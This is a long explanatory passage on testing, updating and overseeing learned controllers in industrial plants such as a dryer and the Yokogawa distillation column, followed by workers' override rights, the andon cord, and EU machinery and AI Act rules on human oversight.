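In shadow mode, version 8 receives live readings and calculates setpoints, but the equipment does not use those setpoints. This tests the new version on current materials and sensors, including combinations that never occurred in the old records. Engineers have to define beforehand what counts as a dangerous decision, such as any setpoint that would scorch the load in the simulator. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away an awkward result. Operators can review the largest differences between the two versions' setpoints, which also lets them see early how the new version behaves.

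Shadow mode doesn't test how a new version handles the results of its own decisions. Suppose version 8 proposes 172 °C while version 7 sets 164 °C. Five minutes later, the readings show what happened at 164 °C, and version 8 makes its next proposal from those readings. Nobody finds out whether it would have recovered from choosing 172 °C. A controller whose individual decisions all look reasonable could still drive the dryer into swings that never appear in the shadow record. Replay has the same limitation, so engineers also need to let the new version control the simulator and then, under close supervision, the dryer itself.

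### How much a clean record proves

Suppose version 8 makes 600 decisions in shadow mode and none is dangerous. If the decisions are independent and the true share of dangerous ones is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/600, which gives a convenient rule for any clean record of n decisions:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 600 = 0.5%

The record is therefore consistent with one dangerous decision in 200. At that rate, a controller that decides every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, would make about 0.7 dangerous decisions a day. The dryer's controller decides every five minutes, so it would make about 1.4. Even if a limiter stopped 99% of those, about five a year would get through.

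The dryer makes 600 decisions in about two days. The rule also works with days instead of decisions. After t days without a dangerous decision, the rate could still be as high as 3/t a day. To show that the rate is below one a year, the plant would need three years without a dangerous decision.

The real bound is weaker because successive decisions are not independent. A setpoint at 14:25 usually resembles the one at 14:20, since the granules are much the same. Suppose the 600 decisions cover twelve loads of fifty decisions each, and a controller that handles a load well at the start nearly always handles the rest of it well. The plant then has something closer to twelve independent results than 600. With twelve clean loads, the upper bound is:

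1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22% of loads

A plant learns more from shadow mode by running it with different suppliers, in wet and dry weeks, and in hot and cold weather, since more decisions on the same load would add little.

An update restarts the count of clean days, because the earlier record belongs to the old version. If the plant replaces the controller every month, no version has more than about 30 clean days, and the bound never gets better than one dangerous decision in ten days. This is true even if each update is an improvement. Engineers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying the same cases through both versions. Where the setpoints agree, the earlier results are still some evidence about the new version, though the two versions could still differ on the next case.

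### Putting a new version into service

Once the responsible people have approved version 8, operators need to be told before their shift what the controller will do differently, because a version number alone is no use to them. The notice could read: "From 06:00 on Tuesday, the controller will cool the air before a dry load arrives instead of afterwards. Expect drops of up to 10 °C while the outlet reading is still normal." Operators should also try the new version in the simulator, where they can learn what to expect without risking a load.

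The notice also has to cover interventions. Herrmann wants every reconfiguration to be transparent and explainable, partly because it can change what an intervention does. For example, under version 7, capping the dryer's air at 160 °C might have made the controller slow the feed. If version 8 keeps the feed rate up and lets the granules come out damper, an operator who uses the cap as she always has will get a result she didn't intend.

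Rollback means returning to the previous version. It should need less approval than an update, because the plant has already approved and used that version, and on a night shift there may be nobody to ask. Engineers have to keep the previous version installed, with its limits and screens, and test the switch before they need it. Rollback can become impossible without anyone noticing. If the plant fits a stronger burner after the update, the previous version will have learned the behaviour of the old one, and the fallback controller may be safer.

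After the update, the plant has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the process or its materials that makes a frozen model less accurate. Drift can be too small to trigger an ordinary alarm. In the earlier example, the software predicted the product's moisture with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. Suppose its errors normally average 0.3 points but have risen to 0.5 because the dryer is wearing out. Each one is still within the margin. Engineers can detect the change with a running total, which they update every hour and never let fall below zero:

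new total = old total + size of error − 0.4

Normal errors of about 0.3 keep the total near zero. Errors of 0.5 add 0.1 to it each hour, so an alarm set to sound at a total of 2 goes off after twenty hours.

A drift alarm is a reason to investigate, and retraining is only one possible response. If soot is blocking the burner, a retrained controller would compensate for it and hide the need for cleaning. If the moisture sensor is crusted, retraining on its readings would build its errors into the next version. Software that retrained and installed itself whenever it detected drift would make both mistakes without anyone approving the change.

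### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented industrial example of such a process is Yokogawa's AI control of a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, then part of the chemical company JSR. The project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022, to prepare for and complete 35 days of continuous AI control. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the algorithm learned to control the column there. They then checked the resulting model against past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred.

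The engineers next tested the AI on live data, checking stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to the staff interview, operators at this stage typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. This goes further than shadow mode because engineers can see how the column responds to the AI's decisions, but a person still sees each setting before it takes effect. After this stage, the AI controlled the valves directly for 840 hours. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

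The companies report that the column then needed monitoring but almost no human intervention, and made only products fit for sale. They also report a later 40% saving in steam compared with manual control of the same column, which doesn't show how the AI would have compared with a newer conventional controller. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that nobody had observed any problems during nearly a year of operation. By the 3/n rule, a year without problems is compatible with an average of up to three problems a year, if they occur independently.

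It is unclear which version of the model produced that record. According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during its maintenance shutdown. According to the interview, a new version "with even higher stability" went into operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts may be true if the old model could have stayed in use but the engineers chose to improve it anyway. But if the version changed, the 35 days and the following year are evidence about different models.

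The staff describe a sensible way to make further changes. The current model keeps the liquid within about 5% of its target level, and they want to keep it within about 2%. If the new model they are building doesn't work, they will return to the current one. They can also stop the AI and go back to normal control.

Yokogawa has since made this kind of control a regular product. When Yokogawa (2025) announced a new generation of its CENTUM VP control system in June 2025, it cited the technology's official adoption at a chemical plant as experience in combining the technology with the control system. In *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), Yokogawa announced a further version with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Plants that buy it will still need the testing that took JSR and Yokogawa so long.

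Yokogawa introduced the agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant one subsection of the gas-treatment unit at a time, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. This limits how much of the plant a bad model can affect at first. Preliminary results show 10 to 15% lower use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% lower power use. Operators also report far fewer manual interventions. That could mean the agents rarely need correcting or that operators have stopped checking them, and only drills or a review of spoiled production could show which.

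The German company Evonik takes a more cautious approach at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that recommend operating conditions, which operators review before they adjust anything. After one distillation process got a dashboard with these recommendations in late 2024, its daily steam use fell by an average of 6%, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Evonik is now developing a way to send the AI's results to the control system automatically. This change would need the same approval and testing as a new model, even if the model stayed the same, because operators would no longer review each recommendation before it took effect.

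## Who may intervene, and what protects a worker who does?

A plant that sends a model's setpoints straight to its control system has to decide who may overrule them. The operator of the invented dryer has a switch to manual mode, but in an earlier example management let only the process engineer use it. The operator could have pressed the switch, but she would have risked her job. Her manager's permission would have removed that risk only until he changed his mind. A right set out in law or in an agreement with the workforce is more secure, because the employer cannot take it away alone.

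### The right to stop work in danger

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for labour standards. Article 13 of its *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981) requires countries to protect workers from "undue consequences", in line with national conditions and practice, if the workers leave a work situation that they have reasonable justification to believe presents "an imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. Under Article 19, a worker has to report such a situation to her supervisor at once, and the employer can't make anyone return while the danger continues.

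The convention binds only countries that have ratified it. However, the ILO has counted a safe and healthy working environment among its fundamental principles since 2022, as Malaysia's workplace safety regulator points out in a handbook on workers' rights (DOSH Malaysia, 2026).

The European Union's *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) sets minimum rules for member states' laws. Under Article 8, employers must enable workers to stop work and go to a place of safety if there is serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. They may not put workers at any disadvantage for leaving.

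Article 8 also covers a worker who stays and acts. If she sees a serious and imminent danger to herself or other people and can't reach her superior, the employer must ensure that she can take appropriate steps with the knowledge and technical means she has. She is protected unless she was careless or negligent. Suppose hot exhaust air from the dryer is leaking into a room where two technicians are working, and the process engineer isn't answering his phone. The operator could rely on this rule to take the burner out of automatic, even though management has reserved that decision for the engineer.

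Workers in the United States have a narrower right. According to *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the federal safety law generally doesn't entitle employees to walk off the job because of potentially unsafe conditions. An employer may ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal work for that reason. The regulation's rationale is that employers will usually correct a hazard once they know about it, and if they don't, employees can ask for an inspection.

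There is an exception for emergencies. *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, from the federal regulator OSHA, lists four conditions that must all hold. First, the worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the employer has not done so. Second, she genuinely believes that the danger is imminent. Third, a reasonable person in her place would agree that somebody could be killed or badly hurt. Fourth, there isn't enough time to have the hazard corrected through an inspection or another regular channel. OSHA advises her to stay at the worksite until the employer orders her to leave. If the employer retaliates, she has 30 days to complain.

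The ILO's wording protects a worker who reasonably believes she is in danger, even if she turns out to be wrong. The US exception also depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time. The European directive's article on leaving mentions only the danger itself, so if a worker runs from steam that she mistook for smoke, her protection would depend on how her country has put the directive into law.

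### Where these rights stop

Most of a dryer operator's decisions don't involve danger to anyone. She may want to lower the air temperature because a load is about to scorch, slow the feed screw because a bearing sounds worn, or ignore a recommendation to replace a pump. None of the three rules gives her a right to do these things, even if she is certain the software is wrong.

Some serious hazards develop slowly. Suppose the operator thinks that over-dried granules may start to smoulder in the storage silo during the next few days. The directive requires her to report shortcomings in the protection arrangements, and she can appeal to the safety authority if she thinks the employer's measures are inadequate. But the directive gives her no right to change the dryer's setpoint on her own judgement unless the danger becomes imminent. It also forbids workers to disconnect safety devices arbitrarily,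 so the right to act in danger doesn't let them alter equipment in any way they choose.

### Rules that workers help to write

An operator's authority to intervene over quality, wear or doubtful recommendations has to come from workplace rules. In Germany, employees can influence these rules through a works council, which they elect to represent them. The Works Constitution Act (available in English from the Federal Ministry of Justice) gives the council several kinds of power.

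Under section 90, the employer has to inform the council in good time about planned working procedures, including the use of AI, and consult it early enough for its objections to influence the plans. Under section 80, the council can demand the documents it needs and call in outside experts. It normally has to show that an expert is necessary, but not when it has to assess AI. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, rates a failure to provide the information as a medium legal risk, because a council can enforce its right to the information in court.

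An employer who has informed and consulted the council can still go ahead over its objections. Section 87 gives the council a stronger right, co-determination, which means the employer needs its agreement on the subjects the section lists. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its decision replaces the agreement. Overriding a machine isn't one of the listed subjects.

However, the list includes "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". A log of interventions shows who overrode the dryer's learned controller, when and why, so a works council could well argue that it is such a device. An employer who wanted the log would then have to negotiate, and the council could ask in return for a written right to override and a ban on using the log in performance reviews. The list also covers accident prevention and the conduct of employees,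 but it is less clear whether a rule about the manual switch would count as either.

The result would be a works agreement, which applies "directly and mandatorily". An employee such as the night operator can't sign away her rights under it without the council's consent, even if a manager asks her to. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice. Its rules then stay in force until there is a new agreement, but only on subjects that the conciliation committee could have decided. An override right that the employer granted voluntarily could therefore lapse, but it would be more secure if the council could connect it to a part of the Act that lets the committee decide.

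A union contract can also go further than the law. In the United States, OSHA can't enforce contract clauses that let employees refuse work, so workers have to enforce them by other means, such as the contract's grievance and arbitration procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, waiting for an arbitrator generally doesn't extend the 30-day deadline for a federal complaint, so a worker who wants to use both routes should file the complaint first.

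The wording of an agreement matters as much as its legal force. A clause that promises "human oversight of AI" would hardly help an operator whose manager tells her to leave the dryer in automatic mode, because both could claim to be following it. A useful clause would state which actions she may take without asking and what her managers must do afterwards.

### What happens after someone pulls Toyota's cord

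The best-known arrangement of this kind is in Toyota's car plants, where a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the assembly line. The cord is part of the andon system, named after the signboard that shows where help is needed. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, every worker may stop the line over something they perceive as a threat to vehicle quality, a reason that the right to leave dangerous work doesn't cover.

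When a worker pulls the cord, a numbered lamp lights up on the signboard and a supervisor hurries to the worker's station to help. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at which everyone has finished one complete job, and stops there unless the problem has been solved. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes this description from Toyota itself. Another Lean Blog article (2026) cites a handbook by Liker and Meier for a delay of perhaps 5 to 30 seconds between the pull and the stop.

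The delay between a pull and a stop makes each pull less disruptive. A worker who is unsure whether a bolt is loose can ask for help without halting everyone else, and if the line does stop, nobody is halfway through a job. She also doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop the line, because it stops by itself unless someone deals with the problem in time. In the earlier dryer example, the operator phoned the engineer, who told her to leave the controller alone. The dryer would also have kept running if he hadn't answered.

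The team leader's work continues after the line restarts. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) summarises an account by Harada in which the leader first contains the immediate problem. Between calls, the leader investigates what caused the earlier ones and tries to prevent them from recurring. This gives workers a practical reason to pull the cord, since it may spare them the same problem later.

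The plant also has to employ leaders who aren't fully occupied with making parts. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. If each call took a leader two minutes (an invented figure), the calls would take about 67 hours a week, not counting time spent investigating causes.

The same BBC report gave a figure of about two pulls a week for Ford. Differences in size or in what the plants counted may explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. More likely, Ford's workers seldom felt able to use the cord, or had another way to get help. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* describes pulling the cord at Toyota as an expected part of the job and warns that other companies can't get the same benefits by copying pieces of the system. Most of these accounts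 come from Toyota or its admirers, so they are better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how much it improves quality.

The dryer could have a similar button. When the operator presses it, the software stops the air temperature from rising and alerts the process engineer. If neither of them has resolved the problem within five minutes, the fallback controller takes over. This can't work exactly like Toyota's system, because granules keep drying while people talk and there may be no engineer on site at night. The plant would need to put someone on call and choose a waiting time short enough not to damage the most delicate load.

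### Why permission goes unused

Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, says workers leave cords unpulled because of what they personally stand to gain or lose. When a worker pulls the cord, her station's number lights up, a supervisor walks over, and everyone knows who interrupted the work. If she stays quiet, the defect may turn up later in another department, and nobody will connect it with her. Staying quiet is the sensible choice for her, even when it is expensive for the company. This is a consultant's opinion rather than a research finding, but a worker supervising a learned controller has similar reasons to hesitate.

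In the earlier example of 1,000 setpoints, the dryer operator corrected 14 bad ones and needlessly replaced 49 good ones. Suppose a needless override costs €20 in gas and lost output, and a bad setpoint costs €200 on average if nobody corrects it. Her overrides then save the plant:

14 × 200 − 49 × 20 = €1,820

She may still look like a poor operator. The 49 needless overrides lower the output figures for her shifts, while a load she saved from scorching looks like any other good load. If her bonus depends on tonnes per shift, the needless overrides reduce it, and she earns nothing extra for saving a load.

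Fear of being wrong does further damage because good overrides are often wrong. With the same costs, overriding pays off when the chance p that a setpoint is bad satisfies:

200 × p > 20 × (1 − p), or p > 9%

The operator should therefore step in even when she thinks the controller is probably right. If her supervisor judges each override by whether it turned out to be necessary, she will learn to wait until she is nearly certain, and by then the granules may have scorched. Graban argues that the supervisor's reaction matters most when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row. On these figures, 78% of the operator's overrides are unnecessary, so she will often be wrong twice in a row.

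Graban suggests asking whether anyone has used their authority to stop work in the past month, and what happened to them afterwards. A plant can compare the answers with the results of its simulator drills. The dryer's controller chooses 96 setpoints per shift, or 8,640 in a month of 90 shifts. If 2% are bad, operators have about 173 occasions to intervene that month. If they catch 70% of the bad setpoints in the simulator but override almost none in production, they probably know how to recognise a bad setpoint. The plant should then check whether targets, bonuses or supervisors discourage overrides before it pays for more training. It should also check that the live screens show what the simulator shows.

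### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Software designers often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person can check or change what the system does. Herrmann and Pfeiffer argue that companies also have to keep the organisation in the loop. Their example is software that predicts when machines need maintenance. According to Herrmann's summary of the argument, many employees will dare to reject the software's recommendation only if the organisation protects that decision or even encourages it.

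Managers have to make clear who may start which kind of intervention, and under what conditions. Team leaders have to prepare people to intervene and support them when they do. Employees also need to know that their colleagues and supervisors will recognise the effort. Other departments need to know about interventions too. If the dryer operator slows the feed, the packing line has to know that less product is coming, or somebody there may start looking for a fault.

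Herrmann adds that management should check whether interventions were reasonable. These reviews can help find faults in the system, but they can also discourage people from intervening, because a review can easily feel like an interrogation. The dryer's managers could reduce this problem by reviewing overrides in batches, with the operators present and without names, and by including some cases in which someone should have intervened but nobody did.

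The argument is plausible, but Herrmann offers no field study in which a company introduced these practices and measured what changed, and he says the idea still needs empirical cases. The difference between Toyota and Ford fits the argument, as do the phone calls at the ENEOS Materials plant, where uneasy operators asked whether they could stop the AI instead of stopping it themselves. The calls probably prevented needless stops, but on a night when the AI was wrong, calling first would have delayed the operators' response.

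To test the argument, a company could introduce the new practices at some of its plants a few months before the others. It would then compare the two groups of plants on how many bad setpoints operators corrected and how many good ones they replaced. Counting total overrides wouldn't be enough, because encouragement could increase both the correct and the mistaken ones.

### Who answers for a spoiled load

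Suppose a load scorches because of a false reading from the moisture sensor that the controller, its limiter and the operator all rely on. The incident report lists the operator as the person supervising the dryer. She is the easiest person to blame because she was there, and whoever writes the report can say that she "failed to intervene". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside; similarly, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

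Alternatively, responsibility should follow actual control. An investigator could check the five conditions for control by asking whether the operator knew the dryer's operating scope, could see its current state, and had the means, time and permission to act. In this case she couldn't see the state of the granules. The people who gave the controller, the limiter and the operator the same sensor had more control over the outcome than she did. If she had instead been restarting a pump on another unit when the load scorched, the investigator would have to consider the responsibility of whoever wrote the staffing plan.

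If people answer only for what they control, they have a reason to avoid control. An operator might prefer to have no override authority, and a manager might prefer not to know how many units the operator supervises. So people must also answer for control they could reasonably have had. A manager is responsible for never asking about the workload, and an operator is responsible for ignoring a clear alarm without a good reason.

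European safety law already follows part of this reasoning. Workers must take care of their own safety and that of others as far as possible, in accordance with their training and instructions. But under Article 5 of the European Union directive, the employer remains responsible despite these duties, so it can't escape its own safety duties by writing "the operator monitors the AI at all times" into a job description. The article concerns health and safety, so it doesn't protect an operator whose manager blames her for a scorched load.

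### The case for limiting overrides

Employers have good reasons not to let every worker override everything. An override can create a hazard. If the dryer operator stops the feed to save a load but leaves the burner on, the granules still inside take all the heat and scorch. An override can also surprise colleagues, as when someone takes over a setting and goes off shift without telling them. In experiments under time pressure, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

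Quality can suffer even if each override seems reasonable. Suppose a customer accepts granules with 7.5 to 8.5% moisture, and the learned controller keeps every load between 7.8 and 8.2%. One operator overrides it to make her product half a percentage point drier, and another overrides it to make his half a point damper. Their loads then range from 7.3 to 8.7%, and some fail the specification. Herrmann accepts that contracts or laws may require standard procedures that rule out some interventions.

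These are strong arguments for limits, but they don't justify making an operator ask before every intervention. The limits can depend on what an action could damage. On the dryer, lowering the air temperature usually produces damp granules that can be dried again, while raising it can ruin a load. A written authority could look like this (all entries are invented).

| Action | Who may take it | What has to follow |
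|---|---|---|
| Press the emergency stop when someone may be in danger | Anyone on site | No discipline for a reasonable mistake |
| Lower the air temperature, or switch to the fallback controller | Operator, without asking | She notes the reason, and the engineer replies within a day |
| Take over temperature and feed rate by hand | Operator, without asking | The engineer on call joins her within fifteen minutes, by phone or in person |
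| Raise the temperature above the controller's setpoint | Operator and engineer together | The change ends with the load |
| Change the 200 °C cut-off | Nobody during production | A safety review decides |

Under the second row, the operator who prefers damp granules can turn the temperature down on every load. The engineer's reply is meant to address this. If he sees the same reason ten times in a week, he can explain why the controller's setpoint is sound or arrange to have it changed. Without those replies, operators would either keep making needless overrides or conclude that nobody reads their notes and stop writing them.

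## What does the law require of machine makers and employers?

An operator with written authority to lower the dryer's air temperature can do so only if the manufacturer has given her a control for it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is the main European law on how manufacturers must build machines. It applies to companies that make machines for the European market, including a plant that builds one for its own use. Other laws set most of the duties of employers who only buy and use machines.

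The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Many position papers contained requests to delay the parts on cyber-safety, which include the section on control systems. In April, the European Commission foresaw no delay, according to its draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment in July did not change the date, and in August *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, still listed that date.

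### What a machine must let people do

Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. The table shows how those most relevant to control apply to the invented dryer.

| Section | Requirement | On the dryer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6 | The machine communicates its planned actions, such as what it will do and why | "Raising the air to 168 °C at 14:25 because the feed is wetter" |
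| 1.2.1 | It takes no action outside its "defined task and movement space" | The learned controller can't reverse the feed screw |
| 1.2.1 | It is possible "at all times" to correct it to keep it safe | Someone can cap the air temperature even while the controller's software is restarting |
| 1.2.4 | Stop controls take priority over start controls | A start command can't cancel the operator's stop |
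| 1.2.5 | The selected mode overrides all others except the emergency stop | In manual mode, the controller can't replace the operator's 150 °C |
| 1.2.6 | Losing the network connection causes no hazard | The burner stays under control if a remote model stops responding |
| 1.7.1.1 | Information is unambiguous and doesn't overload the operator | The screen shows the next setpoint and its main reason, not every calculation |

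These requirements apply only to hazards, which Annex III defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health. In an earlier example, the operator entered 150 °C to rescue an over-dried load, and the learned controller replaced it with 172 °C. Section 1.2.1 would support her demand for a way to correct the controller if over-drying could start a fire, but the manufacturer does not have to provide one if over-drying only spoils granules.

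Section 1.2.1 also does not specify who must be able to make the correction. A manufacturer might argue that its own technicians can correct the dryer remotely at any hour, though that argument fails for a hazard that develops in two minutes. The rule on modes covers only the modes the manufacturer has chosen to build, so it doesn't require a manual mode.

The limit on the task and movement space restricts what the controller may do but doesn't ensure that it does its task well. A controller that chooses 176 °C for a dry load is working within its permitted range. If that choice could hurt someone, another part of section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to ensure that errors in the control system's logic don't lead to hazardous situations.

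The rules on stopping are more precise. Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and the power to the actuators must then go off. If the power has to stay on, as when a robot arm holds its position, the control system must monitor the stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, so it may leave the dryer's fan running. It must work in every mode, but the manufacturer may use it only as a backup to other protection. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on it to make up for a controller that can dangerously overheat the dryer.

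Section 1.2.1 also requires that machines be able to log interventions and versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Both kinds of record may be used only to prove to a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine conforms. These provisions give operators no right to see the records, even when they are blamed for an accident.

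### Requirements that pull against each other

Section 1.1.6 directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, while section 1.6.4 directs them to limit the need for operator intervention. A dryer that rarely needs intervention leaves its operator mostly monitoring, which people do badly over long periods. Asking her to approve every setpoint would keep her busy, but an approval every five minutes would let the machine set her work rate, which section 1.1.6 also discourages.

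The sensible solution is to rely mainly on alarms for monitoring and give the operator enough time to respond. A manufacturer shouldn't solve the problem by writing "the operator must watch the screen continuously" in the manual, because the regulation, like IEC 61508, ranks information for users last among the ways of reducing risk.

Section 1.6.4 is in the chapter on maintenance, next to rules about cleaning and isolating machines. It probably applies best to workers who have to reach into a machine to clear a jam. It limits the need for operators to intervene rather than their ability to do so. Where intervention is unavoidable, it must be easy and safe.

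A second conflict is between two rules in section 1.2.1. Manufacturers must prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could cause a hazard, yet it must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine. To satisfy both rules, a manufacturer must work out which changes are dangerous and when. If stopping the feed with the burner on could start a fire, the software can cut the burner whenever the operator stops the feed. Raising the 200 °C cut-off is dangerous in almost any situation, so nobody should be able to do it from the control room.

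A manufacturer could avoid much of that analysis by locking every setting that isn't needed to keep people safe. None of the provisions discussed here clearly forbids this. A plant that wants its operators to be able to cap the air temperature to protect quality should therefore require this control in the purchase contract.

Explaining planned actions can also conflict with the rule against overloading the operator, since few people would read 96 explanations in a shift. The screen could always show the next setpoint with a short reason, give details on request, and highlight only unusual changes.

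### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The rules on planned actions, on the task and movement space, and on correction at all times apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the dryer clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether version 7 does, because engineers trained it and then froze it.

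Intertek (2025), a company that tests products for manufacturers, argues that a frozen model counts because its behaviour still comes from training rather than written rules, which makes it hard to predict. Intertek adds that the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen, so a rule limited to continuous learning would miss most of them. The company could gain business from the wider reading, but the argument is still reasonable.

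The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. "Self-evolving" ordinarily describes something that changes itself. Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards they can foresee at the time of sale from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. A frozen model has no intended evolution unless the manufacturer plans to update it.

The answer affects which machines need an outside assessment. According to a European Parliament summary, the products that always need one include self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Suppose a robot maker builds in a frozen neural network that stops the arm when a person comes near. On the wide reading, a notified body, an organisation officially approved to assess products, must examine the network. It would examine only that embedded system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination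 of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). On the narrow reading, this rule would require no outside assessment.

The dryer's learned controller performs no safety function, so it doesn't need this assessment on either reading. But on the wide reading, the rules on planned actions and correction would still apply to it, because they aren't limited to safety functions.

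The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that will cover AI, among other topics. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, expects it in the fourth quarter of 2026. The guide won't be binding, since officials explained at the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice. Until the court rules, a manufacturer that treats frozen models as self-evolving may pay for an unnecessary assessment, while one that doesn't may be selling machines illegally.

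### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

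Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, which in a factory means the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use if the system may be dangerous. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

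Articles 14 and 26 cover most of what a worker needs to control a machine. Article 14 covers knowledge of the machine's operating scope, awareness of its current state and the means to intervene, while the authority required by Article 26 gives the worker permission to do so. The articles do less to ensure that the worker has time to act, because neither limits how much other work an overseer may have. An operator who has training and authority but must also supervise five other units might satisfy the wording and still reach the dryer too late.

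### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

High-risk AI in machinery was due to come under both articles by August 2027. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The provisions that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines are mainly the rule for classifying systems, an article on testing in real-world conditions, and some final provisions.

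The Commission must now put AI requirements into Annex III through delegated acts, detailed rules that a law empowers it to make. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, which they can extend by another two.

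| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for certain listed uses, including some in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | The delegated acts for machinery must apply by this date |

The Commission must carry over Article 14, so human oversight should return as a duty of manufacturers, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. A manufacturer may therefore have to build a robot that a competent person can oversee, while no equivalent AI rule requires the employer to put a competent person with authority in charge of it.

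The delegated acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. An AI system in a machine generally qualifies as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product must undergo an outside assessment. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever else it does.

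The hypothetical dryer's learned controller is meant to save gas and keep moisture steady, while a separate cut-off guards against fire. The controller would therefore probably fall outside the new requirements. If the plant removed the cut-off and relied on the controller to prevent fires, the controller would be a safety component.

The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects which systems the new oversight requirements cover. If the frozen network that detects people near a robot needs no outside assessment, it may not be high-risk either. The requirements would then not apply to it, even though a worker's life may depend on it.

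The content of the delegated acts was still undecided in the summer of 2026. An article in Social Europe, an online magazine, reports that the Commission has launched a proposal to add the requirements, but that nobody yet knows precisely how each safeguard will carry over. EUROGIP wrote in August that the safeguards' effectiveness would depend on the exact content of future acts.

Meanwhile, the existing Annex III applies in full from January 2027. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist for machinery. If a high-risk system complies with AI Act standards that the European Union has officially recognised, authorities presume that it meets Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI.

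Standards for AI in machinery have been slow to appear. In January 2025, the European Commission requested standards covering AI safety features. Three months later, a representative of the European standards organisations told its expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested that this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. Guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026.

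### The union criticism and the case for one set of rules

In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. The system doesn't recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake himself. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation fears that the move will weaken the safeguards meant to prevent such failures, and writes that the Machinery Regulation currently contains "no equivalent AI-specific obligations".

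Comparing Annex III with the AI Act's requirements shows how far that claim holds.

| Subject | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Annex III at present |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Correction at all times and communication of planned actions; nothing specific on automation bias |
| Records | Logs of the system's operation | Data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year for authorities |
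| Risk assessment | Continues throughout the system's life | Includes hazards from intended self-evolving behaviour |
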